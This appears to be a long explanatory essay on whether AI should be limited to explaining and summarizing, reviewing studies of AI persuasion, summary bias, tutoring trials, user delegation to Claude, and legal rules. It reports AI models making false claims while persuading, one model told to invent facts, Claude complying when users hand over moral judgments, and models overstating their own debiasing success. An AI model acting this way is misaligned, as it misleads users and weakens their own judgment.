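An AI has more room to sway people when it explains than when it summarizes, because it can choose which facts to bring in and can respond to what the reader says. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of how much this can change people's views. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to persuade each person of one of 707 positions. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation.

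The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's opinions by almost 12 points. The average conversation took nine minutes. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. These are large effects for a few minutes of text, but the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through such conversations.

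Hackenburg and colleagues also had the models try different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. The best strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved them by 10.6. Appeals to moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

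The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of relevant information, which is also what an explainer does. This complicates the case for limiting AI to explanation. A regulator reading the transcripts might object to the emotional stories but approve the facts, which were what changed people's minds.

People should change their minds when they learn relevant facts, and an explanation that could never do this would be useless. But the models chose facts to support one side, as the prosecutor did when he designed his investigation, and they got many of them wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other strategies it made fewer than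 10, and 78% were accurate. Telling it to use facts therefore gave people roughly twice as many true claims, but also about four times as many false ones.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims a model made, they found no sign that inaccurate ones were more persuasive. So a fact-checking filter could remove the false claims and leave most of the persuasive power. A fair explainer would also have to include the facts that count against its position, which no filter for falsehoods can ensure.

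In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might come to out-persuade even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

All these models were told to persuade, while an explainer in the levee town would not be. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models take systematic political positions when people ask them everyday political questions, and that these positions differ between models. In a preregistered US survey experiment, those positions influenced readers' attitudes. A model's leaning can also vary by subject, so one that is liberal overall might be conservative on climate change. A voter who expects a liberal slant from a chatbot could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

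The same ability can correct mistaken beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used facts to answer the specific evidence they gave. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A fact-checker who reviewed a sample of the AI's claims rated nearly all of them as true, so an AI can persuade people with facts without sacrificing accuracy.

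Most people would count that as a success, but the AI was steering the conversation in a direction the researchers had chosen beforehand. They were entitled to choose it because the evidence on most of these theories is very one-sided. A question such as whether to evacuate a hospital is different, because honest people who know all the facts can still disagree. An AI that argued for one answer with the same skill would take over part of a decision that belongs to the town.

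### Compared with human summaries

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that nobody gets neutral information now. If an AI didn't summarize a forty-page report on a levee, a tired deputy would, or the contractor who built the levee and has a reason to play down the seepage. AI summaries should be compared with whatever people would otherwise read.

The best evidence for this defence comes from a study of news summaries. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had the AI features of three web browsers summarize each one. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted, often because the AI had added background or reworded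 a point loosely.

The summaries were also less slanted than the articles. On average across the browsers, about 1,650 of the 5,396 ideologically slanted articles got a less slanted summary, while about 440 of the 8,381 neutral articles got a slanted one. The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. Someone who reads only one partisan outlet would probably get a fairer account from the browser's summaries.

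But the browsers didn't treat both sides alike. Microsoft Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues think this may be because the articles express praise and criticism in different ways. Even if that fully explains it, a Republican reader would still get a less favorable picture of Republicans than the articles gave.

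A calmer summary isn't always fairer. If an inspector writes an alarmed report because the levee is about to fail, a summary that removes the alarm leaves out something the mayor needs. The accuracy score also counts only the sentences in the summary, so a summary of the car accident that described the weather and the road sign correctly but left out the collision would score 100%. The study is therefore good evidence about errors and political framing, but it provides little evidence about omissions.

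Comparisons between expert writers and AI favor the experts, at least for older models. PsyPost reports that expert summaries of medical research in *NEJM Journal Watch* were much less likely to overgeneralize than chatbots' summaries of similar research. *LLMs are metaphor machines* cites a 2024 report to an Australian parliamentary committee that found AI summaries significantly less accurate than human ones and too focused on unimportant details. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have closed, but it isn't safe to assume that it has.

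An AI summary may be worse than one by a careful specialist but better than one by a partisan or a contractor with something to hide. Many people who use AI summaries would otherwise have read nothing. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic. That is a benefit even if the summaries were not perfectly neutral.

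Comparing AI with a single human summarizer understates the risk in one way. Human summarizers have different slants, which partly cancel out across a country. If 100 towns each rely on their own deputy, some deputies will play down floods and others will exaggerate them. But if all the towns use the same model and it plays down floods slightly, every town will be a little less prepared. A slant too small to matter in one town could add up to a lot of damage across all of them.

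### Testing the remedies

The most common remedy is to link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. This is well suited to catching errors. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when a model gave its sources, which is some evidence that it works. But links only help if people follow them, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to the pages behind it. Links also don't reveal omissions, because they only cover what the summary includes.

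Staff don't always carry out the checks their organization requires. In October 2025 the Norwegian News Agency published a story about a security report from the telecoms company Telenor, and several newspapers ran it before anyone noticed that AI had made up much of it. According to *LLMs are metaphor machines*, the agency's rules already told staff to use only its internal AI tools, which included one for checking quotations, but whoever produced the story had not followed those rules.

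Changing the reading order is easier. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI summary had less influence on people who had already read some of the reviews. A mayor who can't read forty pages can still read the inspector's own conclusions before opening the summary. The software could also show a few passages from the source first. Reading source material first reduces the influence of good summaries as well as bad ones, so it makes most sense when the decision is serious and the reader has some time.

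A second summary protects against omissions less than it might seem to, because summarizers often miss the same things. If three summarizers each had an independent one-in-five chance of missing the ventilator patients, all three would miss them less than 1% of the time. But in the car accident study, two models wrote ten summaries each, and only one of the 20 mentioned the collision. Someone who took one summary at random from each model would have had a 90% chance of getting two that left it out. A second summary is more useful if it comes from a person, or from a model asked a different question, such as "What in these pages would make it a mistake to evacuate?"

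A developer could also have a model remove the slant from a text. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested this on short pieces of partisan news text and found that rewording them made conservative readers more receptive without putting off liberal ones. However, the models overestimated how well their changes had worked. An AI's assessment that its summary is balanced is therefore weak evidence, and developers should test the summary on readers from both sides. The study didn't show that the method works on full articles, and a text that readers like better isn't necessarily fairer.

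Omissions need a different kind of test, which could be modeled on Sim, Eiger and Kohno's study. They knew what the central details of the clip were, and counted how many the summaries included. Before relying on an AI, a town's staff could take 50 old reports, mark the fact in each that turned out to matter most, and check whether the AI's summary included it. If all 50 summaries did, the town could be fairly confident that the AI leaves out such facts less than 6% of the time, because an AI with a 6% omission rate would pass only about one time in twenty. The town would then have a track record for the AI's summaries, as it can already have for river forecasts.

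The result would depend on who marked the facts. If nobody marked the ventilator patients, the AI could leave them out every time and still get a perfect score. The town should therefore have the hospital director mark the same 50 reports independently, and require the AI to pass the test against both lists.

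## Whether tutoring builds judgment and whether users keep to it

A mayor who gets accurate, complete summaries of every levee report may still be bad at deciding when to evacuate. Supporters of the restriction hope that people who use AI to understand a subject will become better judges of it. The restriction also depends on people stopping at the explanation, although the same chatbot will usually give a judgment to anyone who asks. Classroom trials have tested how much people learn from AI, and records of real conversations show what they ask it for.

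### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a large high school in Turkey. The researchers randomly divided about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly 1,000 students, into three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem relied on the same ideas as one of the practice problems.

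During practice, one group of classes had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The third group had a version of that chatbot instructed to give hints and never reveal a full solution. Teachers had also given this version the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
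|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

Each AI group's score is the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no measurable difference to exam scores.

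The ordinary chatbot's instructions also gave tutoring as its goal, but they required it to follow the student's instructions carefully, and the students' most common message was "What is the answer?" A developer therefore can't limit an AI to explaining and summarizing just by calling it a tutor.

The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so Bastani and colleagues checked whether its mistakes explained the lower exam scores. When its reasoning was faulty, students did worse on the practice problem. But they showed no sign of repeating the fault on the matching exam problem, as they should have if they had learned the wrong method. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, though students could easily have caught them. The students most likely copied the answers without reading the working.

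Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the hint-giving tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more, but only a trial that varied the two features separately could settle the question.

The trial is also less favorable to tutoring than the practice scores suggest. Students who had practiced with hints did no better on the exam than classmates who had practiced with a textbook, yet they believed they had done significantly better. Students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot did worse and didn't notice. People who can't tell how much they have learned will find it hard to choose between a tool that teaches them and one that gives them answers.

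### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding the ideas behind the library, reading code that used it, and finding errors in that code.

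The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

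Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let the AI write the rest | 4 | 35% |
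| Repeatedly had the AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. The seven who asked only about concepts used AI roughly as the restriction would require, and they finished quickly while learning about as much as people without AI. But they chose to work that way and may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so making the others ask only about concepts might not have raised their scores to 65%.

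The results also don't neatly match the restriction's categories. The two best scorers let the AI write code, which the restriction forbids, and then studied it. The four worst scorers mostly asked the AI what was wrong with their code, which sounds like asking for an explanation. Learning seems to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves, and a rule about the AI's outputs controls that only indirectly.

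Losing a skill isn't always harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who has satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars. They argue that the loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. Finding errors is that kind of skill for anyone who has to check an AI's work.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that AI help can also make people give up sooner. They contrast current AI systems with a mentor, who follows a learner's progress and cares more about it than about immediate results. A mayor facing a hard decision with no obvious answer needs persistence more than a student with a textbook problem does.

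### From knowledge to judgment

Mathematics exams and coding quizzes don't test whether someone can weigh the danger to hospital patients against a 0.3 chance of a flood. Few studies of AI in education have tested that kind of judgment. For a Stanford review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a repository of 1,686 papers and judged that 52 had strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the 52 tested tools for students.

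Walker and colleagues conclude that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand new material than when it does the work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI or with traditional resources. Those who used AI knew more afterward, and still did a week later. The benefits lasted better among students who mainly asked the AI for explanations than among those who mainly had it draft their essays. But in a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues with nearly 7,000 American middle-school students, an AI tutor slowed students' practice and didn't improve their learning overall.

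*AI is in nearly every classroom* reports a 2026 OECD finding that students often do better work with AI, but that the improvement tends to vanish, and sometimes reverses, when they lose access to it.

A few trials come closer to testing judgment. Kao and colleagues had 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan do inquiry exercises. Some used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which prompts students with questions, some got feedback from classmates, and some got neither. The Study Mode group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. In a British trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 discussed mathematics with human tutors or with LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. Those who used LearnLM did at least as well as those with human tutors, and were better at applying what they had learned to new topics.

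These are the best signs that tutoring can improve people's thinking as well as their memory. But both trials were small, and in the British one an expert tutor checked every message before the student saw it, a check few users could expect. Skill in argument is also only part of judgment, since a student can argue well for or against an evacuation. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves solved more new puzzles afterward, but their solutions could be scored against a correct answer, which may not exist for the mayor's decision.

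A German experiment is less encouraging. Stadler and colleagues had 91 university students research a scientific topic for 20 minutes, using either an early version of ChatGPT or Google's search engine, and then write recommendations. The students with ChatGPT found the work less demanding than those with Google, but their reasoning was worse. The setup resembles the proposed restriction because the AI supplied information and the students made the recommendations, although some may also have asked ChatGPT what to recommend. The result fits the evidence in Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), which warns that ordinary chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance.

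An AI that only informs may therefore leave people worse at judging, because they come to understand a question partly by finding and comparing sources themselves. The trials also lasted from a few minutes to about a year, and a flood engineer's judgment takes much longer to develop.

### What people ask a chatbot for

Researchers in these trials gave people a tool and a task, but people who choose their own often want more than an explanation. The education think tank FutureEd cites an Anthropic finding that many college students seem to use AI to get answers.

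Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, later helped run another that gave some of 193 Turkish teachers an AI assistant for a semester. The teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they hardly revised, and their students became less motivated. Sungu told FutureEd that students use AI as "an answer machine" and that teachers may be doing much the same.

Junior software developers seem to decide for themselves which questions to take to AI and which to take to colleagues. In 12 of the 13 interview accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked colleagues about business rules and the overall design of the software. Most of those interviewed also said that learning with AI was shallower.

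The developers used AI to choose libraries, which the restriction would not allow because choosing a library for someone is a recommendation. They took questions about what the company wanted to people who worked there, which is closer to the economists' distinction between predictions and payoffs. They probably did so because AI didn't know the answers, so the habit may not last once companies give AI access to their plans.

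Sharma and colleagues provide the most detailed record of people handing over judgments to AI. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and rate the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Two of their measures are close to what the restriction forbids: people leaving moral judgments to the AI, and people leaving it decisions or actions that depend on their values. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the research.

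| What the user handed over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case, a user might ask "should I send this now?" but keep control of the decision. In a moderate case, the user regularly asks Claude what is right or what to do. In a severe case, the user routinely leaves moral questions to Claude, or has it make many decisions in different parts of their life.

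Across all levels, people handed over value judgments to some degree in about 2% of conversations, and decisions or actions in about 3%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure, 3% would be 3 million.

Even so, these rates greatly understate how often people would break the restriction. The ratings counted help with technical tasks as harmless, and about 40% of the conversations were about software, where Claude often does the work itself. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, which Sharma and colleagues cite, also found that people rely on AI to help with decisions at work. The restriction would stop much ordinary use to prevent a far smaller number of worrying conversations.

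The worrying conversations were mostly about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some people asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back to say "it wasn't me". A rule that covered only personal decisions would catch many of these cases without restricting programming work.

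Asking for a verdict isn't always a mistake. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring becomes harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. They could seldom observe this harm directly, so most of their figures measure the potential for it. People may also have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it without telling Claude.

### Asked and unasked verdicts

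A conversation can go beyond explanation when the user asks for a verdict or when the AI offers one unasked. In the moderate and severe cases involving value judgments, nearly all users asked for a verdict outright, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely disagreed with the answer. Anthropic describes these users as giving up their judgment voluntarily, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

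This result partly follows from Sharma and colleagues' decision to define these cases by whether users delegated a moral judgment. If a woman asks only whether couples commonly argue about money and a chatbot replies that she should leave her husband, the measure might miss the case because she delegated nothing. A developer could look for unrequested verdicts by sending a chatbot thousands of purely factual questions and counting how many replies include a recommendation.

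Developers can remove verdicts that users didn't ask for without taking away anything users wanted, but to stop giving verdicts on request, they have to refuse their customers. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have made judgments or acted against their own values because of the conversation, partly because the researchers identified such cases by looking for signs of regret. Users who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings.

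A company that trains its chatbot to please users in the moment could therefore teach it to give more verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to score answers roughly as people would. This one had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a judgment, collected 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting them made little difference, in either direction, to how often Claude took over.

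In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, worrying ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. People may have grown more comfortable asking for personal advice, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Products that withhold the answer

Some products try to keep users thinking for themselves with study modes that ask questions and give hints before they give answers, if they answer at all. In *What Educational AI Should Refuse To Do*, the English teacher Towle (2026) proposes that such tools should not supply the student's claim, choose the evidence, settle questions worth leaving open, or replace the student's final judgment. Her rule about evidence is stricter than the restriction, which would let an AI find and summarize the evidence as long as a person drew the conclusion. The German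 experiment gives some reason to think she is right, at least for people who are still learning.

Withholding answers can work with the right support. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning. It could not answer for them, and it encouraged them to reflect on their strategies. In Sierra Leone, an eight-week trial with 1,423 students tested Google's Guided Learning in mathematics lessons. Scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the students also worked in pairs, had goals set by their teachers, and took part in class discussions, so the AI may not account for the whole gain.

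Withholding answers doesn't always help, though. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Students who got the answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who got encouragement and hints first. This seems to conflict with the Turkish trial, perhaps because the Turkish students could ask for the answer before trying anything, while the American students got it after submitting their work. If that explains the difference, a tutor should wait for an attempt and then answer freely. Two other trials in the Stanford review found no significant learning benefit from making students try first or from offering help before they asked for it, so the best timing is still uncertain.

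The larger problem is that users can switch from the tutor to another tool. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a staff member watched each class to make sure nobody opened another website, but a student at home can paste the same question into an ordinary chatbot.

When Shen and Tamkin first tried to run their experiment online, about 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another platform where they could record participants' screens. These participants were paid and wanted to finish a task. Students who care about a subject might be more disciplined, but those with a deadline might not be.

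Rismanchian and colleagues' study of 3.2 million interactions with the mathematics platform ALEKS suggests that many students use chatbots to get answers instead of working problems out themselves. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which they can't. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on word problems when working unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of getting word problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, enough to take a student from 70% correct to about 64%. The researchers didn't observe chatbot use directly, but it is hard to think of another reason why only the problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot would be affected.

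OpenAI has tried to set a limit for adults too, saying in August 2025 that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions and not answer for them. This applies the restriction to the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found the most cause for concern, without affecting people who want help with code. But the statement doesn't show whether ChatGPT's behavior changed. To find out, researchers would have to put the same personal questions to the versions from before and after the policy, and check what users did next. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner and gets a list of considerations may reflect on them, or may just keep asking "so, should I?" until the chatbot answers.

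Anthropic says its safeguards mostly work on one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over many exchanges. A user might ask fifty small questions about what to text someone, none of which looks like handing over a decision. To notice the pattern, a developer would have to track what each person asks over weeks, and some people would object to being tracked more than to the AI giving them advice.

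A strict rule against deciding for people could also do harm in an emergency. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, including abuse and thoughts of suicide. Sharma and colleagues say a person's immediate safety should come first in such cases. Someone whose partner has just become violent needs to be told to get somewhere safe, even though that is a recommendation.

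## How laws and courts draw the line

A chatbot developer can change its policy on giving verdicts at any time, but lawmakers must write rules that courts can apply to unfamiliar software. Several legal systems now separate informing from deciding, but they use different tests: the type of output, how heavily the reader relies on it, or whether the reader can check it. The same output can pass one test and fail another.

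### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result, and have a human step in.

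The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since a company could have its software produce a number and leave the last step to somebody else. The German credit agency SCHUFA worked this way, and its practice led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, that lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. A supporter of limiting AI to explaining and summarizing would defend an AI forecast in much the same way.

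The court rejected this defense. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about a person, and that SCHUFA did this automatically. The score also affected people significantly, since a German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 forbids it unless an exception applies.

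The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank had decided, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation of its method, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know the method. A town could end up in the same position. A resident asks why she had to leave her home, the mayor points to the forecast of 0.3, and the software company replies that it never told anyone to evacuate. (Article 22 itself would not help her, because a forecast about a levee is not a decision about an individual based on her personal data.)

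Of the legal tests, only this one takes full account of Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof that a sender can achieve as much with information as with recommendations. Its result depends on what happens after the output is given, regardless of how the output is worded.

But a test that depends on how lenders use a score is hard to apply in advance. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges took the crucial fact, the banks' heavy reliance on the score, from the German court's description. If another lender gives the same score little weight, it is only information, and SCHUFA can't tell from the score alone whether it will count as information or as a decision.

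Agreement with an AI's output is also poor evidence that people rely on it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may be copying the score, or they may have studied each file and reached the same conclusion because the score is accurate. Giving them practice files with altered scores would help distinguish the two, like the test claims a regulator could send an insurer. Without such a check, a reliance test will tend to count a system as more of a decision-maker the more accurate its forecasts are.

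### Preparatory work under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems first by their purpose. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants or helping judges to research and interpret facts and law. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The list has gaps. *AllotNet* notes that the entry on public assistance covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, so a charity that ranks its own applicants for aid usually falls outside it.

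Article 6(3) then exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify in four ways. It may do a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. It may improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It may check whether decisions depart from an earlier pattern, such as when a teacher marks one class more harshly than usual, provided it doesn't replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as indexing, searching or translating files, which are examples from the Act's preamble.

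This is the closest thing in law to a list of comprehension roles, but it has one large exception. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A SCHUFA score or a forecast that a claimant will stop looking for a job could therefore never count as preparatory work, even if an official weighs it carefully.

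Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a benefits office has an AI condense each claimant's file to one page. Writing "she is unreliable" would be an evaluation, but "she missed three appointments" looks like text processing. Yet if the summary omits that she was in hospital on all three dates, it may well change the outcome, even though it contains no evaluation. The exemption depends on how the summary influences the decision, which nobody can tell from the summary alone.

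The company that makes a system is the first to assess whether it is exempt. A company that thinks its system is exempt must write down why and register it in an EU database before selling it, but doesn't need anyone's approval. Over time, companies will probably stretch an exemption they grant themselves, unless regulators regularly read the explanations.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties for Annex III systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. With that delay, courts would be unlikely to rule on the meaning of "preparatory" before 2028. The same package would reword Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate a decision.

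### The FDA and the basis for a recommendation

American law on medical software depends more on whether the reader can check the output. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency applies the Act's four criteria for this exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but companies take it into account when they plan.

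To stay outside the definition of a device, the software must not analyze a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as a lab result or a published guideline. It must give support or recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

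These criteria nearly reverse the restriction. A program may rank the treatments for a patient's irregular heartbeat without counting as a device. A program that gives one specific directive fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements against a program that recommends a single antibiotic if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. But a program that measures a lump on a scan and recommends nothing still counts as a device, because a doctor can't redo the measurement by reading the patient's notes.

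Software that remains a device is not banned, but the regulator examines it so that each clinician does not have to examine each recommendation. Someone has to check the output in either case, and the law assigns that job to whoever is best able to do it. Asking who should check the output is therefore more useful than asking whether to allow recommendations at all.

The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what data the software needs, how they developed and tested it, and which patients they tested it on, so that a doctor can judge whether her own patients are similar. The software should also point out missing or corrupted data for the individual patient. A levee summarizer built to this standard would alert the mayor if it failed to open page 31, but not necessarily if it read the page and left out the ventilator patients as unimportant.

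The FDA considers how much time clinicians have when it judges whether they can check software's output. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but software that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that clinicians in a hurry are unlikely to review the basis for the output, and that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and that it still hasn't defined "time-critical".

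Applied to the levee, the FDA's approach would let the town use an unregulated evacuation adviser two days before a storm. For a decision at three in the morning, when the mayor has ten minutes, it would require someone to have tested the software beforehand, which the mayor would want anyway. The tested software could still give commands in emergencies, when Bragg and colleagues thought commands were most useful.

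The fourth criterion is weak because it covers only whether doctors can check the software's recommendations, and they may not do so. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not stop clinicians from following a biased model. Under the guidance, developers may sometimes need to run usability tests. If every developer had to plant errors in such a test and report how many the clinicians caught, the criterion would measure how well clinicians check.

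These rules may soon change for chatbots. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that structure in principle but wants refinements. Neither criterion directly measures whether the clinician can check the answer.

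Doctors' and hospitals' organizations are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, a rule that relies on the doctor's approval puts the responsibility on someone who can't do the necessary tests.

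### Therapy in Illinois, prescriptions in Utah

Illinois draws the line mostly by what the AI produces. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting work such as keeping records. If a therapist uses AI on recorded or transcribed sessions, the client has to consent in writing. The Act forbids therapists to let an AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions. An AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

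The Act is stricter than the restriction in one respect, because it forbids an AI from explaining to a client, as part of therapy, why crowded trains make her panic. The restriction would allow that explanation. The Act is looser in another respect, because it lets an AI recommend a treatment plan if the therapist approves it. The legislators seem to have cared more about who talks to the client than about who thinks of the plan. That priority is defensible for therapy, where the conversation is much of the treatment.

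The Act also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Someone in Chicago can therefore still ask an ordinary chatbot about her marriage, and Sharma and colleagues found that people handed over their judgment most often in conversations like this. A rule aimed at a licensed profession is easy to enforce because the state can identify the professionals, but because it covers only that profession, it misses most of what people do with AI.

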